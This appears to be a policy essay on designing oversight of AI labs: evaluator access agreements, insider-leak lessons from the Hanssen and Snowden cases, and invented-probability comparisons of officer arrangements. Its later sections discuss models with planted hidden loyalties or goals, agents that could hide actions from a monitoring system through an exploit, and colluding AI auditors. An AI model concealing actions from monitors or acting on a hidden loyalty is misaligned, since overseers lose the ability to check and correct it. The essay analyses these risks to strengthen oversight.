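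This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks. It also makes informal tips from employees less useful, though they have mattered before: OpenAI's directors learned of an unapproved GPT-4 test in India when an employee mentioned it in a hallway. Apollo could use such a tip to decide which records to request. If the records lay outside its agreed scope, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish only the fact of that refusal.

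Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access. All three dismissed researchers considered the new agreements a retreat from that promise. According to the thezvi post, the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's Slack, its internal messaging system, and can speak to only some of OpenAI's staff. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and as a first phase, so broader access may follow. Still, Anthropic's arrangement with METR is clearly closer than OpenAI's agreements to having an overseer who can enter any compartment.

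### Money and the evaluators' own security

METR relies on donations. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. It takes no payment from the labs for its evaluations, but according to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free access to their models for evaluations, research and engineering.

METR has $71 million in commitments, so it could probably afford to lose the tokens. Access would be much harder to replace, because only Anthropic and OpenAI can provide their internal records. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

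Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators are expertise and independence. Evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic. But it partners with Anthropic to help corporate clients adopt Claude, so a damaging report by Faculty could hurt Accenture's sales. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are "only useful if people can trust what they report". Disclosing how much Accenture earns from work with Claude would help readers decide how far to trust Faculty.

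OpenAI's commercial ties include one with Goodfire, which it had considered buying for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites. Goodfire reportedly refused, which suggests some independence. But if it might reconsider such an offer one day, it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. This incentive matters less for work meant to help OpenAI's own researchers than it would for a public audit.

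METR is funded by donations, which frees it from most of these conflicts, but it still has to protect the secrets it holds. It disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either case. By November it had studied unreleased models from four developers and had staff working at Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees, so a spy who got into its files might learn about several labs at once.

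## The Hanssen and Snowden leaks

Two leaks from US agencies are good reason to fear that one person with broad access could leak everything they can see. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent whose job was to catch Soviet spies, sold secrets to Moscow on and off for 21 years. Edward Snowden, a contractor who ran computers for the NSA, gave journalists a large archive of its documents in 2013. Hanssen helped inspect FBI offices for about a year, though neither man was an inspector general.

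### Hanssen's posts at the FBI

The fullest public account of the Hanssen case is *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence, which involved finding Soviet spies and recruiting Soviet officials as informants. Several of his posts let him see far more than his own cases.

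| Period | Post | What it let him see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 1979 | New York counterintelligence squad | The office's counterintelligence database, which he managed |
| Early 1980s | Budget Unit at headquarters | Sensitive information from every part of the Intelligence Division, used to justify spending to Congress |
| Early 1980s, and again from 1987 | Soviet Analytical Unit | The FBI's most sensitive informants and technical operations against the Soviet Union |
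| 1990 to 1991 | Inspection Division | Records of the field offices whose performance he helped to rate |
| 1995 to 2001 | Liaison post at the State Department | Thousands of classified FBI documents, through a computer system |

Hanssen told investigators that he found his second posting to the Soviet Analytical Unit "overwhelmingly attractive" because it let him see so much. An oversight post at an AI lab could attract a spy for the same reason, so the lab should vet applicants for it at least as strictly as it vets anyone who handles model weights.

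Of Hanssen's jobs, the inspection post was the closest to an overseer's, and he abused it. He gave the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, inspection reports and documents that he took from the offices he visited. But by then he had been working for the KGB for about five years, and he had learned many of his most damaging secrets as an analyst. In October 1985 he named two KGB officers who were secretly working for the FBI, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. Both were later executed. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames had betrayed them that June, so Hanssen confirmed what the KGB had already heard.

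### Why the FBI didn't catch him sooner

Hanssen spied from 1979 to 1981, from 1985 to 1991 and from 1999 until his arrest in February 2001. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that he was often reckless but escaped detection because the FBI's security relied on trust. He deposited much of the KGB's cash in an account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. In 25 years the FBI never gave him a lie-detector test or asked for a detailed statement of his finances, and it rechecked his background only once.

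The FBI's computer system could record searches, but nobody reviewed the records unless someone had alleged wrongdoing. Hanssen regularly searched for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. In 1999 he came across the FBI's investigation of his own spying and saw that it was focused on an innocent CIA officer.

Colleagues had noticed that Hanssen was careless with secrets, and some informally tried to restrict his access, but nobody recorded his violations in his personnel or security file. In 1990 his brother-in-law, another FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor dismissed the report, and no rule required him to pass it on.

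When the FBI learned in 1986 that Motorin and Martynov had been arrested, a task force tried to find out which FBI employees had known about the two men. It couldn't, because document controls were poor and staff had ignored need-to-know rules. A lab that records everything its oversight officer opens could at least check, after a leak, whether the officer had opened the leaked material.

Hanssen said he would "never have done it" if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. A convicted spy has reasons to blame lax security, but his behaviour partly supports his claim. He broke off contact in 1991, when he knew the FBI and CIA were starting a new search for a spy, though the collapse of the Soviet Union may also have been a reason.

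One of the inspector general's 21 recommendations was to consider more frequent lie-detector tests, more thorough background checks and more detailed financial disclosure for employees with unusually broad access. The FBI's computer system was still insecure more than two years after the arrest, and a 2007 follow-up found that security had improved but some fixes were incomplete, according to Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007).

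### Snowden as an administrator and an analyst

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor Edward Snowden* (2016) describes his two jobs at the NSA in Hawaii. In the first, from spring 2012, he was a systems administrator employed by Dell. Administrators keep computers running and move files between them, so they can often reach documents they have no reason to read. Part of Snowden's job was to transfer large amounts of data, so his copying didn't set off any alerts.

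In late March 2013 Snowden became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, where he studied foreign hackers to help defend US military networks. An analyst needs to read documents on particular subjects but has less reason to move whole collections. The job gave him access to more documents, but he had to return to his old workplace after hours to take copies away. An organisation can therefore let someone read widely without making it easy to remove what they read.

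Nobody has established exactly how many documents Snowden took. The House Intelligence Committee says he took more than 1.5 million, a figure its *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) calls an estimate. Barton Gellman, one of four journalists to whom Snowden gave documents, disputes the figure in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He quotes Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as saying "we assume that he took" every document Snowden could reach. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said the agency could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded".

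By August 2016, the press had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 of the 1.5 million documents. Snowden says he hasn't shared the full collection with anyone. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million anyway, because it couldn't tell which ones a foreign government might have.

### Snowden's reasons

In his first public interview, published by The Guardian in June 2013, Snowden said he didn't want to live in a society that "does these sorts of things". He later said his "breaking point" was the March 2013 testimony to Congress in which James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, denied that the NSA knowingly collected data on millions of Americans.

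The House Intelligence Committee points out that Snowden began mass downloading in July 2012, eight months before that testimony and about two weeks after a reprimand for an email quarrel with a manager. His first contact with a journalist, in December 2012, also came before the testimony. The testimony therefore can't explain why he started, though it may have strengthened his resolve.

Snowden says he raised concerns with more than ten officials. The committee found no evidence of this and noted that he never contacted the NSA's inspector general. Snowden argued that, as a contractor, he had no protection from retaliation. The committee replied that a Defense Department regulation protected him and that a 1998 law let contractors take complaints to Congress. It acknowledged that the 1998 law didn't explicitly forbid retaliation.

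The committee is a hostile source. It didn't interview Snowden, and it learned what his colleagues had said from officials who had read reports of their interviews. It said that Snowden never obtained the equivalent of a high school diploma, but Gellman says he has seen the official test report, and he gives the diploma's number. Snowden and other critics rejected the committee's conclusions, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016).

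The financial checks that might have exposed Hanssen would probably have missed Snowden, whether he acted from conscience or resentment. An AI lab also needs an oversight officer whom its staff trust enough to approach before they consider going to a journalist.

### What the NSA changed

The NSA had about 1,000 system administrators, The Fiscal Times reported, and in August 2013 Alexander said it was cutting that number by about 90%. He planned to automate much of their work because he thought machines were probably better than people at moving data and securing networks, according to The Washington Times (2013).

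The NSA also began a programme called Secure the Net, which eventually had 40 measures. Its director wanted them all finished by June 2015, when the agency told Congress it had completed 34. Congress asked for an independent check, and the resulting report, the Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), examines seven measures that the auditors considered especially important for preventing leaks by insiders.

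| Measure | What the auditors found |
| --- | --- |
| Limit administrators' access according to their tasks | Done |
| Count administrators and remove access they didn't need | Done |
| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly done; server racks were unlocked at three sites |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly done; some high-risk users weren't covered |
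| Monitor privileged users with software | Not fully done |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not done |

Privileged users have more access to a computer system than ordinary work requires. Data transfer agents may use removable media, such as portable drives, to move data into or out of a system. Before the programme began, the NSA didn't know how many privileged users or data transfer agents it had. It had kept a list of each by hand, but by the time of the audit it had lost one list and the other was corrupted.

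The NSA made all its data transfer agents and many privileged users reapply for their access. It then reported these purges as reductions, although it had no reliable earlier figures for comparison. The numbers in both groups rose afterwards. The Defense Department Office of Inspector General said the NSA should have used the new counts as a baseline for cuts. Because privileged users and system administrators are different groups, the audit doesn't show whether Alexander achieved his 90% cut.

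The NSA called its progress "a good news story". It said it had acted urgently after the leak and that no measure could eliminate the risk from insiders. The auditors agreed that the risk couldn't be eliminated but thought a proper plan would have reduced it further. They examined only seven of the 40 measures, so the programme as a whole may have gone better than the part they audited. But outsiders with access to the NSA's records and buildings found that it hadn't finished work it had reported as complete. An AI lab that says it has restricted access to its weights should have to show an independent overseer how many people had access before and after.

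The House Intelligence Committee summarised the audit's main findings in its report on Snowden, released in declassified form in December 2016. The audit itself stayed secret until June 2017, when the government released a redacted version after a freedom of information request, according to Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* (2017).

### Three kinds of access

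"Full access" can mean the right to ask for any record, standing access to every record, or the ability to copy records in bulk. A lab can grant these powers separately, and they carry different risks.

| Power | What the holder can do | Example | What the holder could leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right to ask for any record | Name a record and receive it, without a refusal | The inspector general's inquiry into Hanssen | Whatever the inquiry has collected |
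| Standing access | Open any record at any time | Hanssen's access to FBI case files, which came close to this | Anything the holder can find, a little at a time |
| Bulk copying | Take large collections out of the system | Snowden's work as an administrator | Much of the archive at once |

The inquiry into Hanssen shows how much an overseer can learn by asking for records and interviews. A team of ten obtained more than 368,000 pages from five government bodies and conducted more than 200 interviews. It wrote a 674-page top-secret report, a 383-page version with the details of the most sensitive sources removed, and a 31-page public summary. But the files such a team collects are worth stealing, so an AI lab's officer should return records when an inquiry ends and keep only the findings and a list of the records they read.

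An oversight officer needs the right to ask for any record, including one from the lab's most secret project. The officer also needs standing access to the model registry and to records of computing use, since nobody can ask for a file without knowing it exists. Standing access to all the lab's code, research notes and messages is harder to justify, because most of this material will never matter to an inquiry.

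The main objection to relying on requests is that a project's leader could learn of one and delay it, or tidy up the files first. Requests should therefore go to a records team that doesn't work for the project, must answer within hours and may not warn the leader. If that team reports to the chief executive, the officer needs a way to open the files without the team's help. The lab should log each request where the board can see it but managers can't. The log could also protect an honest officer from a false accusation and help settle a dispute like the one over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

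The officer rarely needs to copy records in bulk. Testers can study a model on the lab's own servers without copying its weights, and software can compare a month of computing records with the registry and give the officer only the mismatches. Bulk copying is more useful when the officer suspects that someone is about to destroy evidence, or when the lab might suddenly cut off the officer's access. In either case, the officer could order a sealed copy, which the lab would keep in a separate store that only the officer and someone chosen by the board could open together.

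A rule that two people must approve any large copy might well have stopped Snowden. The House Intelligence Committee thought that this and a few other simple controls would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. Schneier warns in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double staff costs, but a lab could afford it for one small oversight office more easily than the NSA could for 1,000 administrators. The lab's own administrators would need the same control, because people outside an oversight office can leak its files. Snowden didn't work for the NSA inspector general, but he leaked the inspector general's draft history of the 2001 surveillance programme to the press.

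Limits on copying would have done less to stop Hanssen, who could fit the names of two informants into a letter. An oversight officer could likewise leak a new training method from memory. The lab can reduce this danger by having the officer open technical files only when an inquiry requires them. But the officer will still know which models exist and what they are for, and a foreign intelligence service would pay well for that information alone.

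## How the designs compare on leaks and capture

An oversight officer will remember what they see even if they can't copy it, so a lab also has to decide how many officers to have, who appoints them and whom they may tell. The table compares seven cases on these points. "Exclusion" here means someone kept the overseer from learning about a compartment, or from seeing enough of it to judge it.

| Case | Knew the compartment existed? | Could enter it? | Who could remove them? | Whom could they officially tell? | Type of failure |
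| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's privacy reviewers, 2017 | Yes | Partly; not the key meetings | Google's managers | Senior leaders, if managers arranged it | Exclusion |
| NSA inspector general, before August 2002 | No | No | The NSA's director | Nobody, as he had nothing to report | Exclusion |
| OpenAI's board, on the GPT-4 test in India | No, until an employee mentioned it | Yes, by demanding records | The other directors | Each other; the board could act itself | Exclusion |
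| Intelligence community inspector general, 2019 | Yes, from a complaint | Yes, by law | The president | The Director and two committees of Congress | Capture, by removal |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Not publicly known | Mostly; some subjects are off limits | Anthropic | The public, with some redactions | None known |
| Robert Hanssen as an FBI inspector | Yes | Yes, in the offices he visited | The FBI | His superiors | Leak |
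| Edward Snowden as an NSA administrator | Often | Often, through the computers he ran | His employer and the NSA | The inspector general and Congress | Leak |

Exclusion is the most common failure in the table, and it can lead to a leak. Yonatan Zunger, who missed the meeting about his own Dragonfly review, described his findings to The Intercept more than a year later. This was strictly a leak, though many people would call it a public service. An officer who can get a report to someone with authority has less reason to talk to a journalist.

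Some of these cases differ too much to compare. Hanssen had been a Soviet agent for years before he inspected any field office, and Snowden never held an oversight post, so their leaks don't show how often overseers leak. The 2019 complaint concerned a president's phone call, and the inspector general didn't have to get access to a secret technical project. METR's team has been inside Anthropic too briefly for anyone to judge the arrangement. Federal employees also risk prison if they leak classified files, while a lab's staff mostly risk their jobs.

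A further problem with counting cases is that the public heard about these because something went wrong or somebody talked. An overseer who quietly serves the chief executive doesn't make the news, so capture is probably more common than a list of famous cases suggests. Nobody has counted the overseers who did their work without incident, either. A lab can use the cases to see how an arrangement might fail, but not to estimate how likely it is to fail.

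### The trade-off with invented probabilities

The percentages below are made up to show how the risks change with the number of officers. Suppose each officer has a 5% chance of leaking and a 5% chance of being captured during one term of office. A captured officer keeps quiet about whatever the lab's leaders want to hide.

| Arrangement | Chance of a leak | Chance of silence or blocked access |
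| --- | --- | --- |
| One officer who sees everything | 5% | 5% |
| Three independent officers who each see everything | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Three officers with the same appointer | 14.3% | About 4% |
| Two officers who must open each file together | 0.25%, for a leak that needs both | 9.75% |
| Three officers, any two of whom can open a file | 0.725%, for a leak that needs two | 0.725% |

With three officers, the lab avoids a leak only if all of them keep its secrets. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, which leaves a 14.3% chance that at least one leaks. A single honest officer is enough to tell the board, so the officers stay silent only if all three are captured. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000.

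Multiplying like this works only if the officers' failures are independent, meaning that a failure by one makes a failure by another no more likely. Leaks by three people with different friends, debts and grievances might be roughly independent, but not if they kept their notes on the same computer network and a spy broke into it. Independence is less plausible for capture, because the same executives would be pressing all three officers about the same project.

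The third row of the table drops that assumption. One person appoints all three officers, and there is a 4% chance that this person sides with the leaders who have something to hide and chooses officers who will go along. Three officers chosen by an honest appointer could still each give way separately, but this adds only 96% of 0.0125%, bringing the total chance of silence to 4.01%. Going from one officer to three therefore triples the number of people who could leak, but lowers the chance of silence only from 5% to about 4%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, as when two backup pumps both stop because they share a power supply.

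Moving from one officer to three independent ones raises the chance of a leak by 9.3 percentage points and lowers the chance of silence by 5 points. The extra officers are worthwhile if silence would do more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a leak. If the officers share an appointer, the chance of silence drops by only one point, so silence would have to be more than nine times as harmful as a leak.

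Requiring two officers to open each file together has the opposite effect. Both must be dishonest to steal a file that they have no good reason to open, and the chance that both are is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But either officer can refuse to open a file that the board needs to know about. The chance that at least one is captured is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or 9.75%, nearly twice the 5% for a single officer.

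The 0.25% also leaves out leaks from memory. Once the two officers have opened a file for a proper inquiry, either can describe it to an outsider, and the chance that at least one does is again 9.75%. The officers' independence matters here too, because a foreign service that has recruited one could use that officer to recruit the other.

A lab could instead appoint three officers and let any two open a file. Two would have to fail before a file leaked or stayed shut, so the chance of each falls to 0.725% (three possible pairs at 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, plus the chance that all three fail). For files, this is the best arrangement in the table. The officers still need separate appointers, because with one appointer the chance of blocked access returns to about 4.7%. All three would also know what is in the inventory, and the chance that at least one of them reveals it would still be 14.3%.

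Dividing the compartments among three officers limits what any one of them can leak to a third of the secrets. But it also means that capturing any one officer hides a third of the lab's work, and that nobody could connect the four harmless-looking tasks that produced the secretly loyal model in the earlier example.

### Reading the inventory and opening files

Two cases support letting an officer read the whole registry but open files only on request. The NSA's inspector general couldn't ask for access to a programme he had never heard of, and Snowden's archive is the best argument against giving anyone all the files in advance. The drawbacks are delay and the risk that the officer requests the wrong files.

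When the officer does open a project, the files have to include the model's weights and training data. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the American think tank FAI, describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Only auditors who had the weights and training data succeeded, and a team that could only question the model failed. If a company refuses to give outsiders that much access, Forethought suggests that internal teams audit with fuller access while outside auditors work with less. This reduces the risk of a leak but leaves the most sensitive checks to people whom executives can pressure more easily.

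OpenAI has agreed to a form of case-by-case access with the research lab Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff start in early December 2026 with a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests. They can request more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. The arrangement lacks the other half of the design, a full list of what exists, so Transluce can ask only for things it has some reason to suspect are there.

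### Appointers, terms and rotation

The remedy for the 4% result is to have a different body appoint each officer. The non-executive directors could choose one, a regulator another, and a trust with no shares in the company the third. The American inspectors general illustrate the risk of a single appointer. Dozens of agencies have their own inspector general, but one president could dismiss 17 of these officials in an evening and choose many of the replacements. Using separate appointers takes more time and brings in more people who could leak. The appointers also have to be independent of each other in practice, because directors and trustees who all owe their seats to the founder amount to a single appointer.

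The lab will reasonably want some say in who is appointed, at least to keep out spies. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A lab could stretch any of these grounds to reject a critic, but it would gain little if it had to give its reason to the appointing authority, which would then choose someone else.

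Fixed terms protect an officer who reports something unwelcome, provided that they also limit the grounds for dismissal. The removal of the intelligence community's inspector general in 2020 is an argument for such terms. The leaders of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also serve fixed terms, but these last only a year, so anyone who wants another has to keep the company's leaders happy. A non-renewable term of about five years would avoid this, but a lab might then be stuck for years with an officer who is lazy or already captured. If there are three officers, their terms should end in different years so that one set of appointers can't replace the whole office at once.

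Rotation is meant to prevent gradual capture, in which an officer grows friendly with the staff and stops asking awkward questions. There is little evidence that it works. METR acknowledged that its wish for good relations with the labs had affected its work, but rotating individuals would do little about that, because new people at METR would want the same good relations. Rotation can also make leaks worse if it gives an officer access to more secrets, as it did when the FBI moved Hanssen from post to post.

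Rotation also increases the number of people who know the lab's secrets. If three officers serve one after another and each has a 5% chance of leaking at some point, the chance that at least one does is 14.3%, the same as for three officers at once. The harm would probably be smaller with rotation, because old secrets lose value. A departing officer also needs another job, and the obvious employers are the lab and its rivals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods and disclosures of conflicts among its protocols for assessors. A cool-off period usually bars someone from certain jobs for a time after they leave. Somebody would have to pay a full-time officer during that time, or few good candidates would apply.

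### Access logs and refused requests

Hanssen's searches for his own name went unnoticed, which is the best argument for logging what an officer opens and having someone review the log. The reviewer learns what the officer is investigating, so the reviewer should answer to the board. In a pilot in summer 2026, OpenAI also used physical controls. The two researchers from METR and Redwood Research had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Those rules may suit a three-week visit, but a permanent officer can't run a confidential inquiry with a company escort in the room.

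If a project refuses an officer's request, someone outside the lab's management should hear about it. The 2019 notice about the Ukraine complaint supports this, because it brought Congress into the dispute.

Transluce has part of this protection at OpenAI. It will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. METR and Redwood had weaker terms in the summer pilot, when they couldn't independently disclose that OpenAI had redacted something. Transluce can also take a dispute to the company's executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted findings. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so a cross-compartment overseer would also need to report to someone outside the organisation, such as a regulator.

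Each recipient adds a risk of leaks, and a refusal notice reveals that something is being withheld. The notice can be limited to a project number, a date and the reason given. It should also set a deadline for a reply. The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard waited for months at the one step where the law set no deadline.

### Overseers whom the chief executive chooses

Sceptics say that an overseer chosen by the chief executive adds nothing, because no chief executive would choose a dangerous one. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts doubt the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI select them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of an evaluator's team, picks the staff they can interview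 and sets different terms for each organisation.

Interviews are one thing an overseer can lose this way. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet.

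The sceptics are right about deliberate wrongdoing by the person who chooses the overseer. A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would look for an overseer with no interest in training data. But overseers also find mistakes and exaggerations, which they can do without a perfectly independent appointer. Anthropic chose METR, which then reported that the company's public account understated how fast its research was accelerating. Google assigned Zunger to review Dragonfly, and he wrote a damning report. An honest chief executive can also appoint a strong officer who stays on under a less honest successor, as long as the successor can't quickly dismiss that officer.

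Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports four conditions that Anthropic sets for evaluators: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. An evaluator could meet all four and still owe its place to the lab. Adding a fifth condition, that someone other than the lab's executives chooses the evaluator, would address most of this objection.

### Overseers whom the government appoints

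A lab's executives would find it harder to capture a government overseer, but officials may themselves want favours from the lab. Dillingham and colleagues argue that every institution now placed to evaluate frontier models for hidden loyalties belongs to the executive branch, which also has much power over the labs. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. The executive branch also controls chip export licences and can bring antitrust cases. An administration could press a lab to make its models favour the president, or a lab might do it unprompted in the hope of a contract. The administration's own testers would have little reason to look for such a bias.

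Their precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. A federal appeals court called the pressure unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. The episode is therefore good evidence that administrations pressure technology companies, but weaker evidence that they do so illegally.

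Outside evaluators could miss a loyalty of this kind too. In its project at OpenAI, Apollo Research examines whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the company's leaders had installed the loyalty to please an official, the model would be doing what its developers intended.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, either in an existing agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995. The team would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, and would report to Congress and, where possible, the public. Until then, independent researchers could test the commercial versions. This would address much of the conflict of interest, but the plan would not cover a secret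 model that no government office uses. Congress also cannot fully protect overseers. It requires notice before inspectors general are dismissed, but the president ignored that rule in January 2025.

Forethought would spread oversight of a single national AI project across several government bodies, including legislative committees and courts, and ideally allied countries. Separate appointers would again reduce the risk of capture, but more people could leak. State governments could also take part. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. The White House can't dismiss a state attorney general, but a lab will volunteer less information to an office that might sue it.

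The danger moves to the state mainly if the overseer can give orders. An official who can read files and report on them, but can't direct training or use the models, has less power to abuse. Some danger remains, because an administration that learns of a powerful unreleased model can ask the lab for it.

### AI systems as overseers

An AI system could read far more than any officer, and the lab could delete its working notes after each inquiry so that it kept no information to sell. Executives also couldn't pressure it by threatening its career. Anthropic has tried something similar. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and the model wrote a review of the company's own risk report.

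AI investigators were still unreliable in summer 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood had so many records to study that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, their report said the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Models are improving quickly, so this weakness may not last.

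The loyalty of AI auditors will be harder to establish. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among the attackers who might tamper with a model, alongside nation-states, insiders and terrorists. Forethought warns that a project far ahead of the others won't be able to audit its own models reliably, partly because the AI systems doing the audits might have secret loyalties. An executive who can put a hidden loyalty into the lab's coding assistant can probably put the same one into its auditor. Running more copies of the auditor doesn't help, because they would all share the loyalty. If there is a 5% chance that training left a model with such a loyalty, there is a 5% chance that a thousand copies of it will all keep quiet.

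Forethought's remedy is to have comparably strong models from different developers monitor each other. That would be difficult inside a secret compartment, because a lab would be unlikely to send its files to a rival's model. The lab could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers, but that model would probably be weaker than the ones it was checking and might miss what they hid.

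Automated monitors can also have ordinary faults. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood, in their summer pilot, found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this.

Forethought also suggests that AI systems alert independent people if anyone asks for help with a coup. A human officer with a protected post should then enter the compartment, decide whether the alarm is genuine and confront the chief executive. AI could do most of the routine reading, but the officer should choose some files at random and read them without AI help, so that a compromised model can't control everything the officer sees.
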